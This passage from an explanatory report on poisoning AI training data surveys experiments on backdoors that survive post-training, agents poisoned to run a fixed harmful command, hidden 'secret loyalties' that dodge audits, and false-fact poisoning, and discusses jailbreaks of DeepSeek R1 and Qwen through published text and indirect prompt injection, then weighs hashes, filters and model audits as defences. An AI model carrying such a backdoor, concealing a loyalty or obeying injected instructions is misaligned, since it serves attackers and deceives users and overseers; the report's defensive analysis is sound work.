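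The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that rate, before and after clean instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers).

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
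| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Graf and colleagues emphasise that the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept under 15%, but those figures are for a poisoning rate of 0.1%. At the two lower rates, the smallest model kept about 60% and the two largest kept between 14% and 21%. The larger models still lost more of the bias, but the loss was less complete. The remaining effects in the largest models are only a few points and don't rise consistently with the amount of poison, so some of the variation is probably noise.

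In the columns for 0.001%, larger models also picked up more bias before instruction tuning. However, the larger models had larger training sets, so the same share meant more poisoned tokens. The largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, and its bias was less than four times as great.

### From text to actions

In these experiments, the worst outcome was bad text. An AI agent can also act, for example by running commands on its user's computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether poisoned pre-training data could make an agent run a harmful command.

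Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, where 0.1% of the data was poisoned to plant a backdoor. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing tasks correctly. The backdoor survived all three stages. On general benchmarks after pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, so these tests did not reveal the backdoor.

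How often the backdoor worked depended heavily on the cue. In the most successful setting, the largest agent produced the command on 92.7% of test tasks, but with another kind of cue the figure was 10.5%. Both figures count a task as a success for the attacker if the command appears in at least one of 32 attempts. This makes rare failures look common. If an agent produces the command with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once is

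1 − (1 − *p*)³².

An agent that did so in 2% of attempts would score about 48%. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is appropriate because a deployed agent may meet the cue many times and an attacker needs only one success. The score does not measure the risk in a single use.

Hu and colleagues also tried less poison, in single training runs with the less effective cue. The backdoor was very weak but still present. The largest agent produced the command on 0.8% of tasks at 0.01% poison and on 1.4% at 0.0005%, compared with none when the cue was absent. They attribute the higher rate with less poison to noise.

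The paper has three main limitations. Its models are far smaller than commercial ones. The harmful command was a fixed string, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could learn to devise commands to suit the situation, or to slip subtle flaws into different pieces of software. The experiment also left out midtraining, a stage that many developers now add between pre-training and post-training to give high-quality data more weight.

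A model can also learn a response that appears nowhere in its training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models secret responses to secret prompts by altering less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They wanted to help the owner of a dataset detect that someone had trained on it. But their result also means that a developer who searched a corpus for an unwanted response might find nothing, even if the corpus had taught the model to give it.

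### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Banerjee and Aarne write that "larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning, not less". They rely on work by Souly and colleagues and on *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024). The two studies support different versions of the claim.

Souly and colleagues found that larger models needed about as many poisoned documents as smaller ones. They argue that attacks become easier because those documents could come from a growing number of places.

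Bowen and colleagues did find that larger models generally learned unwanted behaviour faster. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. The harmful examples taught the models to comply with dangerous requests, to show political bias, or to write insecure code in response to a cue. The Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend, and Bowen and colleagues call their evidence on the cue-dependent behaviour inconclusive but suggestive. They fine-tuned finished models and measured them immediately, so they did not test whether behaviour learned in pre-training would survive later training.

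"More vulnerable" can therefore mean that a model needs fewer altered documents, learns more from the same ones, or keeps more of the effect after later training. The experiments compare as follows:

| Study | Parameters | Same for all sizes | What happened as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Number of poisoned documents | The backdoor worked about equally well |
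| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Number and share of harmful fine-tuning examples | Most series learned the behaviour faster |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Amount and share of poison | Models revealed more of their prompts; other behaviours showed no clear trend |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Share of poison | Models kept less of a bias after instruction tuning |
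| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Amount and share of poison | Agents kept more of a backdoor after post-training |

The last two rows conflict on whether larger models are more likely to retain the effects of poisoning. Hu and colleagues' most successful backdoor worked on 13.1% of tasks in the smallest agent, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Graf and colleagues, however, found that larger models lost more of their bias, even though they had seen more poisoned data.

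The difference in behaviour may explain part of this. A preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, which instruction tuning changes directly. A backdoor affects answers only when its cue appears, which it doesn't in clean post-training data. But the two teams also used different data, post-training and measures of success. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of behaviour on the same five model sizes, with the same post-training, and saw a clear trend with size only when the backdoor made models repeat their prompts. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that larger models are more or less vulnerable.

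### False facts and general quality

Souly and colleagues' count of 250 can't be applied to a wrong date on the history society's page, because the wrong date is not a backdoor. It has no cue, and unaltered pages in the corpus may contradict it by giving the right year.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied what happens after a model learns a false fact. They continued training eight models on statements that gave the wrong capital for certain countries, with 1,000 statements for each false fact. For comparison, they trained the same models on matching statements with the right capital. When asked directly, the misinformed models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

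The researchers then played a game in which each model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule picked one of eight cities based on the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for the misinformed models than for the truthfully trained ones. A false fact that dominates a model's direct answers may therefore have a much smaller effect on decisions that depend on it. However, the misinformed models also led to other wrong answers more often, so counting only the false capital understates the damage.

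Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts reported more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales, but police had said that 183 people faced legal action, 24 of whom were charged over deliberately lit fires. After this training, the model asserted in 15 of 36 answers about the fires that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. When it repeated the story, it often left out the false number. The posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, far more than a false story normally would in a web-scale corpus, so the experiment does not show how many altered pages would have the same effect in pre-training.

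Poison may also make a model worse in general, without teaching it anything in particular. For this, the share of altered data is the usual measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained with a poisoned share ε with matching clean models. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, and found that it approximately followed

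Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*,

where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Doubling the poisoned share multiplies the damage by 2^*a*.

If training responded smoothly to a small amount of poison, *a* would be 2, because the model's parameters would shift in proportion to ε, and near their best values the loss of quality grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but informative examples in the data. Both *C* and *a* rose with model size. A higher *C* means more damage, but a higher *a* means less because ε is below 1. Whether a larger model is damaged more therefore depends on the amount of poison. Both values also changed during training.

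### Hidden loyalties

The pre-training experiments have shown that altered data can make a model give short, fixed responses to a cue and prefer some named alternatives to others. Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model would pursue an attacker's interests in many situations without a cue and adapt its behaviour to avoid detection.

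They consider it unclear whether poisoned pre-training data could produce this, because an attacker might need to change the model's behaviour very precisely and pre-training data is an indirect way to do that. The experiments give no reason to dismiss that doubt, since even the backdoored agent of Hu and colleagues only reproduced a memorised command.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a model that favours one person's interests under a particular condition. Researchers instilled this loyalty through supervised fine-tuning after pre-training, a stage that web hosts and CDNs can't reach.

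Banerjee and Aarne also caution against taking too much comfort from small models. They think a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in what the model is capable of, and that the same poisoning method could produce both. Data that produces a simple bias in a weak model might then produce strategic behaviour in a stronger one. No published experiment has tested this, and the largest model in the pre-training studies had 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers deliberately include harmless backdoors in their large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and measure which remain at the end.

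## Has it happened, and would anyone notice?

As of December 2026, there is no known public case of an infrastructure operator poisoning AI training data. This conclusion rests on only two targeted searches, of news reports and the wider web, and on the cases collected in published studies. Such searches miss cases that appear only in court files or company records, as well as any that nobody has noticed.

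Studies of data poisoning list real cases, but none involves an operator. Hershkovitz describes four. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to post racist messages within 16 hours of its launch. The Pravda network, a group of websites linked to Russia, has spread material that crawlers may collect. The other two are research by Carlini and colleagues, who did not poison anything, and a 2018 study of how altered medical data could mislead a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Hershkovitz also writes that several recent incidents trace back to state-aligned contractors and vendors, but names none of them, and the footnote for this claim cites academic papers and surveys.

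One accusation of sabotage reached a court, but it was against a developer's own intern. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued the intern, a former doctoral student, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was dissatisfied with how it allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August, but the story spread only in October, through social media posts that put the damage at up to $10 million (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance said its official projects were unaffected. The case concerns code rather than data, but it suggests that an infrastructure operator that discovered tampering by its own staff might not announce it either.

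### The search for bought domains

In their study of lapsed domains, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They also looked for one by searching for domains that had a new owner and pictures different from those in the original dataset. Both would be true of a lapsed domain that someone had bought to poison the dataset.

The original pictures in CC3M were available for comparison, both by hash and with a similarity check, which measures whether two pictures look alike. Among domains with more than ten pictures, the similarity check flagged one. A domain-name speculator had bought it and answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. The hashes flagged two more domains, but neither had changed owners. Their DNS records had lapsed temporarily, and the sites had re-encoded their pictures.

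LAION-400M was harder to check because the researchers had only embeddings of the original pictures, not the files. Embeddings are lists of numbers that summarise what a picture shows. The researchers compared them with embeddings from their own downloads in April and August 2022, and counted a picture as changed if its similarity score was below 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. By April, 175 million pictures had changed since the dataset's release in November 2021. By August, 183 million had changed, about 45% of the dataset, and three quarters of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed picture. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that appeared malicious.

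Most of these changes were probably trivial. The count reached 175 million within five months of the release but rose by only 8 million in the next four, which does not look like websites steadily replacing their pictures. A threshold of 0.99 is also strict enough to count some pictures that a site has only resized or compressed.

The search provides little evidence about operators because it considered only cases where the domain had changed owner. A hosting company or CDN could alter a picture without changing the domain's ownership record, so the search would have missed the alteration.

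Outsiders have since openly tried to poison training data. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI crawlers to spoiled data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data includes code with deliberate errors. It was unclear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies would filter the material out.

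### The DeepSeek case

Banerjee and Aarne present one case of successful poisoning as fact, but their source is a blog post whose evidence is much weaker than this suggests. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", a Chinese language model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories.

Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that make models ignore their safety rules, and had put a collection covering more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model dropped its restrictions in response to a prompt that referred to Pliny's work. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) say that this worked without a live internet connection and conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the GitHub collection. However, they show no training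 data and cite no confirmation from DeepSeek. Their "confirmation" is a social media post by Figueroa.

The prompt could have worked for other reasons. R1 might have learned about Pliny from news articles or social media, or the prompt might have been an effective jailbreak on its own. To establish the cause, someone would need to find the collection in DeepSeek's training data and ideally compare models trained with and without it. It is also unclear whether anyone meant to poison R1, since people could use the published jailbreaks directly.

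Pliny also jailbroke Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and some observers again attributed this to poisoned training data. But Pliny said the attack used the model's search tool to fetch text Pliny had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, told The Stack that he would call this indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads while answering. Prompt injection doesn't change the model, so it stops working if the model can no longer reach the text. Simonovich added that the same text could become data poisoning if a model were trained on it.

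People sometimes confuse poisoning a chatbot's training data with planting false information that it finds through live search. The Schneier on Security post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes someone who published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is too soon for them to have been trained on the page, so they almost certainly found it through live search.

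Even if the GitHub collection did affect R1, this would not be poisoning by an operator. Pliny was an outsider who published text in a repository, and nothing suggests that GitHub altered it.

### Comparing copies of a page

LAION-400M shows how ordinary changes can hide tampering. Suppose someone had altered 0.01% of its pictures, which Carlini and colleagues estimated would cost $60. Those 41,000 pictures would have been about one in 4,500 of the 183 million that had changed. At one minute per picture, checking all the changed pictures would take a person about 3 million hours.

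A developer can narrow the search by fetching the same page from several places at about the same time. This removes most of the differences that build up over months. It can reveal a carrier that alters traffic on one route, or a CDN that sends a crawler one version of a page and a home internet connection another.

Comparing copies of a page cannot reveal a change that an operator makes for everyone, because all the copies will match. An operator that recognises the test connections can also send them the genuine page. Rare changes are easy to miss. The Great Cannon, the Chinese system that replaced scripts in 2015, answered 1.75% of test requests from the addresses it responded to. If every request had the same chance, ten requests would have caught it about 16% of the time.

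Copies can also differ for honest reasons. The German hosting company IONOS has chosen to turn away some AI training crawlers on shared servers because of the load they cause. According to webhosting.today (2026), the company answers crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot with a "Too Many Requests" error but lets through bots that fetch pages for a chatbot's users. SourceHut (2025), a service that hosts software code, responded to disruptive crawlers by installing Anubis, a program that makes some visitors' browsers solve a computational puzzle before they see a page. A crawler that doesn't run scripts would receive the puzzle instead of the page.

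An error message or a puzzle is easy to tell from the real page, but small differences are harder to judge. If someone changed 1887 to 1878 on the history society's page, a similarity check loose enough to ignore a new advertisement would probably miss the change. An exact hash would catch it, but would also flag every page with a visitor counter. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker could deliberately alter a picture while preserving its similarity fingerprint, so the looser kind of check would miss that too.

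### Filtering the data

Filters check the data itself for signs of poisoning, so they don't need a second copy fetched by another route. In principle, they could catch a change no matter who made it, including one that a host shows to every visitor.

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, making a poisoning attack effective also makes it detectable. Their test first scores how badly an example fits a dataset. An example's *p*-value is the share of examples, including itself, that fit no better than it does. The set Γ^ε contains all examples with a *p*-value above a chosen threshold ε.

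If the order of the examples carries no information, a further example from the same source falls into Γ^ε with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For two independent datasets, with thresholds ε and γ, the probability that a further example falls into both sets is

P(in both sets) ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − γ).

With both thresholds at 0.05, this probability is at least 0.9025. If the true probability is lower, the datasets can't be independent samples of the kind the theorem assumes. Esfandiari and colleagues show that an effective attack produces such a violation, and that their test can detect it better than chance, however much computing power the attacker has. The test also runs in a practical amount of time, whereas the running time of an earlier method with a guarantee could grow exponentially with the size of the dataset.

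In experiments on images, the test performed nearly as well as the best existing method. On a set of traffic signs, its rate of missing poisoned data was 1.2 percentage points higher, and its false alarm rate was 0.4 points lower.

The conditions rarely hold for web data. The proof covers examples with labels from a fixed list, such as "stop sign", and web text has no such labels. It also assumes the source was clean at some earlier time, but nobody has a copy of the web known to be clean. It covers attackers who alter existing examples but not those who add new ones. Researchers also use this family of tests to detect ordinary shifts in data, so a test could raise a false alarm just because the web had changed.

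A detector can also be better than guessing and still make many errors at this scale. One that wrongly flagged just 1% of honest pages would flag about 22 million of them in Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl.

Hershkovitz is much more pessimistic, writing that at realistic levels of poison the best detectors do only slightly better than chance. The footnote for this claim cites only one study, of AI code generators. That study doesn't contradict the proof by Esfandiari and colleagues, because the two concern different kinds of data and attack. Neither shows how well a filter would work on a web-scale text corpus. Banerjee and Aarne report that some poisoned post-training data has passed even a filter that had been given a description of how the attack worked.

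Defending against poisoning takes far more work than carrying it out, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, which covers the International AI Safety Report 2026. Strict filters also discard good data. Hershkovitz says that many organisations therefore accept some risk of poisoning.

### Auditing the finished model

A developer can instead test the trained model for unwanted behaviour. This needs no access to the training data, which suits a company that buys a model from someone else. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a large programme on such audits called TrojAI, which began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe two main ways to find a backdoor, which they call a trojan:

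- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there are others to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.
- **Trigger inversion** works backwards from the model to find the cue that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

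Neither approach transferred easily between kinds of model. A technique for image recognition often failed on language, and teams had to work substantially to adapt it. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved challenge because there are too many possible inputs to search and a cue can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

Audits can also find backdoor-like flaws that nobody planted. A model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans", and an attacker may be able to exploit them like planted backdoors. Finding one is useful for safety but doesn't prove tampering.

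Some effects of poisoning don't depend on a trigger in the prompt. Banerjee and Aarne think broad political bias is fairly easy to detect because evaluators can ask a model many political questions. But evaluators would have no reason to ask when a small town's bridge opened, so every audit would probably miss a wrong date.

Discovering a problem doesn't reveal its source either. Banerjee and Aarne point out that it is hard to trace a bias to particular examples among trillions of tokens. Even if a developer found the responsible document, it would still have to work out whether the page's author, host, CDN or archive made the change. Reese and colleagues also report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure the model is clean.

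### How likely is poisoning by an operator?

The absence of known cases is reassuring only if a case would probably have come to light. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the record, that an operator has poisoned training data, and *d* the probability that such a case would have become public. If the record is empty, the probability that it has happened falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

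Suppose *p* is 10%. If 90% of cases would become public (*d* = 90%), the empty record lowers the probability to about 1%. If only 10% would, the probability falls to about 9%. These figures are invented, but the weaknesses of detection suggest that *d* is low for a small, careful change. It is probably much higher for a crude one, such as inserting advertising into millions of pages.

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation states the most likely attackers, because they have strong motives, large budgets and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. A state that can compel an operator to cooperate doesn't need to break in. Hershkovitz adds that some private firms work as ordinary vendors while also serving a state's aims.

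An operator that resists pressure can still be breached, and its systems can fail without an attacker. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (October 2026) disclosed that a configuration mismatch in the company's service for running AI models had triggered a software bug that exposed cached data across requests. The accident did not alter training data, but it shows that customers depend on an operator's competence as well as its honesty.

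Cloud companies may also compete with their customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to AI developers and build their own AI models. But none of Hershkovitz's four cases involves such a rivalry.

There is some evidence that at least one AI company has considered spoiling data that rivals might copy. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (March 2026) reported that the company had accidentally published the code of its programming tool, Claude Code. A programmer who read the code found a setting that sends Anthropic's server a request to add descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions. The apparent purpose was to pollute the training data of anyone who recorded the traffic to build a competing model. This would be a defence against copying, and Anthropic would be altering its own service rather than a customer's files, but it shows that a company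 can see an advantage in giving a rival bad training data.

**Reasons for doubt.** A cloud company caught altering a competitor's data could face prosecution and lose many other customers. States could face sanctions and retaliation, and could waste scarce, undisclosed software vulnerabilities on a lower-priority target, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Uncertainty is also a deterrent, since a host or CDN can't be sure that a change will get past the developer's filters.

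Most attackers also have easier options than corrupting a CDN. Anyone can publish a false page, and live search can bring it to chatbot users within a day, whereas text planted for training may take months to have any effect. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI systems gained 46,000 followers in the first eight months of 2026. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that President Donald Trump had died of rabies.

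However, a false page is visible to everyone, and a search company can remove it from its results. An attacker who wants a hidden and lasting effect might still prefer training data.

Deliberate poisoning by a large company for commercial gain therefore seems unlikely. A targeted change under a government order or after a breach seems more plausible, because the company's own interests would do less to prevent it. The evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate of either probability.

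### Evidence that would change the assessment

The case for concern would be stronger if a government order to alter pages leaked, or if a breach investigation found altered responses to crawlers. It could also become stronger if publishers compared their own copies with an archive and found unexplained changes almost entirely on sites behind one CDN. Ordinary editing would be a poor explanation for that pattern, because it should affect customers of every CDN.

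Researchers could check for tampering by asking publishers to review a random sample of archived pages. If none of 100,000 pages contained an unauthorised change, researchers could be 95% confident that such changes affected fewer than about 3 in 100,000 pages across the whole archive, which would be strong evidence against widespread tampering.

It would not rule out a small, targeted operation. In a crawl of 2.2 billion pages, 3 in 100,000 is 66,000 pages. Even if a developer's filters removed 95% of them, 3,300 would remain, and Souly and colleagues installed a simple backdoor in their experiments with 250 documents. Ruling out a few hundred altered pages would require checking every page.

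## What can hashes prove about a dataset?

No person could check every page in a web-scale dataset, but a computer can if it has something to compare each page with. A list of hashes makes this possible at a cost of a few dozen bytes per page. Carlini and colleagues proposed the following check as a defence against split-view poisoning, in which content changes after a maintainer has indexed it:

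1. When the maintainer indexes an item with content *x*ᵢ, they compute its hash, *h*ᵢ = *H*(*x*ᵢ), and publish it with the item's address.
2. A user later requests the same address and receives content *x′*ᵢ.
3. The user's download tool computes *H*(*x′*ᵢ).
4. If the result equals *h*ᵢ, the tool keeps the item. Otherwise it discards it.

*H* is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is always 256 bits long. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Matching hashes therefore show, for practical purposes, that the user received exactly what the maintainer received. They don't show that the content was correct or that the site's owner wrote it.

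### One change at four moments

Suppose a maintainer hashes the history society's page in March. A developer downloads the page in June and trains a model on it in August. At some point, someone changes the year the bridge opened from 1887 to 1878.

| When the change happens | Who could make it | Does the check in June reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| February, before the maintainer hashes the page | Host or CDN | No. The maintainer hashed the page with 1878, so the hashes match |
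| April, on the live site | Host or CDN | Yes. The developer's tool discards the page |
| April, in an archive's stored copy | The archive or the company that stores its files | Only if the hash is somewhere they can't change it |
| July, in the developer's stored copy | Cloud storage company | No. The developer would have to hash the page again before training |

A check therefore reveals only changes made after the maintainer computes the hash and before the user compares it. It also fails if whoever changed the page could replace the hash.

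This is still a large improvement for index-type datasets, because a host or CDN would have to change the data before the maintainer computes the hash.

Hashes can also preserve an error. If the page already had the wrong year in March and the society corrects it in April, the corrected page no longer matches the hash. The developer's tool then discards the corrected page, while anyone who downloaded the page before the correction has the wrong year and a matching hash.

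### Which datasets publish hashes

Of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues first studied, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with cryptographic hashes of their images, and few users benefited from them. For each of these two datasets, the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, but PubFig users had to run a separate script.

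After the researchers contacted them, maintainers added SHA-256 hashes to six more datasets: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to the domains they had bought, and backed up the hashes in Google's cloud. However, MMC4-FF, OBELISC and Falcon RefinedWeb, which came out in 2023 after the first version of the study, had no such hashes.

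The download tool img2dataset still doesn't verify images by default. According to its page on PyPI, the main repository of Python software, it computes a SHA-256 hash of each image it downloads and stores the hash with the image's metadata. It compares that hash with the dataset maintainer's only if the user turns on verification, which the page suggests for people who want to be "extra safe". Since the tool computes a hash anyway, the main drawback of verification is losing the images it rejects.

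Users also need to know what a published hash covers. The img2dataset page says that LAION-5B provides hashes of the original images. But Carlini and colleagues note that one LAION-5B release had hashes only of each image's address and caption, so replacing an image wouldn't change its hash. A hash of the image alone wouldn't reveal a change to the caption.

The maintainer's hashes are also of little use after the download. By default, img2dataset resizes each image to 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a new JPEG file. This file has a different hash from the original, so a developer who wants to check it again before training must first record a hash of the resized version.

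### What strict checking costs

Carlini and colleagues measured how many images hash verification would discard from CC3M, using a copy of the original images from 2018. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. A user who verified hashes would have kept a third of the original dataset and discarded 62% of the images still available.

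As with LAION-400M, most of the changes were probably harmless, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. Discarding images that fail the check may also remove data unevenly. If a CDN starts compressing its customers' images, all of those images will fail, and a dataset could lose the images from many sites at once.

Security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend in joint guidance on securing AI data that curators regularly download their data again (NSA, CISA and partner agencies, 2025). If an item has changed, the curator should check that it is clean, and remove it or flag it for review. A curator could also publish new hashes for harmless changes, so that users could keep those images. But reviewing millions of images by hand is rarely practical, and automatically replacing the hashes would also approve any malicious changes.

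### Fingerprints that tolerate small changes

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays the same, or nearly the same, when an image changes only slightly. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, so its users can keep images that a website has resized or compressed. Checking images this way discards far less data than requiring an exact match.

The tolerance that saves this data also makes perceptual hashes insecure. Many files match the same hash, so an attacker may be able to make a harmful image that matches it too. Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attacks. These hashes can still catch crude replacements, such as an advertisement in place of a photograph.

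*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that even a minor difference in wording changes a training text's hash, though the meaning may be the same. A looser fingerprint would still match despite such differences, but it would probably also miss a change from 1887 to 1878.

### Digests inside Common Crawl's files

Snapshot datasets can carry hashes too. Each record in a WARC file can contain two, which archivists call digests. The block digest covers the whole stored response, including its technical headers, and the payload digest covers only the page or file. The international standard, ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017), does not mark either digest as mandatory.

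Common Crawl uses an older hash function, SHA-1, for its digests and lists the payload digests in its index. If the crawler cut off a long page, the payload digest covers only the part it kept. Cryptographers have made pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so the function no longer protects against someone who prepares both versions in advance. Making a different file that matches the hash of a page someone else wrote is much harder.

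The digests do catch accidents. Boxman (2024), in *Combine individual downloaded warc.gz files?*, asked on Common Crawl's mailing list why some of his several million downloaded records failed a digest check. When he downloaded one again, it passed. He concluded that his own download program had corrupted hundreds or thousands of records.

A failed check doesn't always mean that a record is damaged. Greg Lindahl, a Common Crawl engineer who wrote the checking function in a popular archive tool, mentioned a disagreement about how to compute the payload digest when a server sends a page in chunks. Tools can also disagree about the name of a hash algorithm. On GitHub, nclarkekb (2022) reported that one tool expected the label "SHA-256" and failed when another wrote "SHA256". Lindahl said he had never surveyed how many of Common Crawl's records fail the check. Without knowing how often records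 fail for such reasons, a researcher could not tell whether a cluster of failures in the archive was suspicious.

A digest stored beside the data offers no protection against someone who controls both. If Common Crawl changed 1887 to 1878 in a stored page, it could compute a new digest and replace the old one in both the WARC file and the index, and every later check would succeed. Amazon, which stores the files, could do the same to the copies it holds. Common Crawl's download program has a similar weakness. *cc-downloader 1.0.1* asks users to verify the program's hash, but the file containing the hash is in the same location as the program, so an intruder who could replace one might be able to replace the other.

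### Copies that other people hold

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director argued that published WARC files can't be edited "without breaking their integrity" (Skrenta, 2025). He wrote this after The Atlantic accused the organisation of misleading publishers who wanted their pages removed. He explained that Common Crawl leaves the pages in its old files but hides them in its public index and excludes them from later crawls. His argument is sound if someone has kept the original file or its hash, because an edited file would no longer match.

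Many people have copies of Common Crawl's data. From February 2025 to June 2026, the ten most used download programs fetched about 411 pebibytes of it (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes) through Amazon's CDN, according to figures in Common Crawl's *Announcing the First Stable Release of CC-Downloader* (2026). But the owners of these copies would notice a later edit only if they compared them with the archive again. The most used program, python-requests, is a general-purpose library that doesn't check WARC digests by itself.

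A small independent record also exists, apparently created for another purpose. Hugging Face's *Common Crawl document-digest bloom filter* describes a compact summary of 30,951,194 payload digests from one crawl. A program can use the summary to test whether a digest was in the original list, with a false "yes" for about one in 10,000 digests that were not. If Common Crawl replaced one of these documents and its digest, the new digest would almost certainly fail the test. However, the summary covers only PDFs and similar files, about 1% of the crawl, so it would not reveal a change to the society's web page.

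### The Constellation project

A more deliberate solution is for the archive to record its hashes somewhere it can't change them. In October 2024, the Common Crawl Foundation and Constellation Network announced a partnership to do this with a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly so that no single one can secretly rewrite it.

That December, Constellation Network (2024) launched a custom blockchain to validate 17 years of crawls, nearly 9 petabytes of data. According to Common Crawl (2025), the plan was to publish hashes of the data on the blockchain, not the data itself, so the press release's description of the result as "a fully immutable copy of internet history" is misleading. Anyone with a copy of a file could check it against the published hash, wherever the copy came from.

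It is unclear how much of this works today. The press release said that developers could already use verified historical crawls, and that the partners would make validation part of Common Crawl's standard releases over the coming months. In April 2025, Common Crawl still expected to deliver the integration later that year. No post title on Common Crawl's blog from then until early November 2026 mentions Constellation or checksums, and *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) does not list the project among the organisation's priorities. Some hashes may be on the blockchain, but there is no public sign that the monthly releases include validation.

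Even if the partners finished the project, it could not show that Common Crawl had received the right page. If the society's CDN gave the crawler a page with 1878, the blockchain would permanently record the hash of a file containing the error. The record would prove only that the file had not changed since the hash was recorded.

The timing of the hash also matters, because a hash can reveal only changes made after it was recorded. If Common Crawl first recorded the hash of a 2013 file in 2024, the hash could not show whether someone had changed the file during those 11 years. Comparing the file with an independent copy from 2013 could reveal such a change.

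Developers who start from a filtered corpus such as C4 or FineWeb would need a further check, because the filtered text doesn't have the same hash as the WARC file it came from. To confirm that the text came from that file, someone would have to repeat the extraction and filtering with the same software and settings and compare the results.

### Merkle trees

Publishing billions of separate hashes on a blockchain would be cumbersome. A Merkle tree combines them into one. Suppose a dataset has four pages, A, B, C and D, where A is the society's page. The archive first hashes each page, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

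*h*_AB = *H*(*h*_A ‖ *h*_B)

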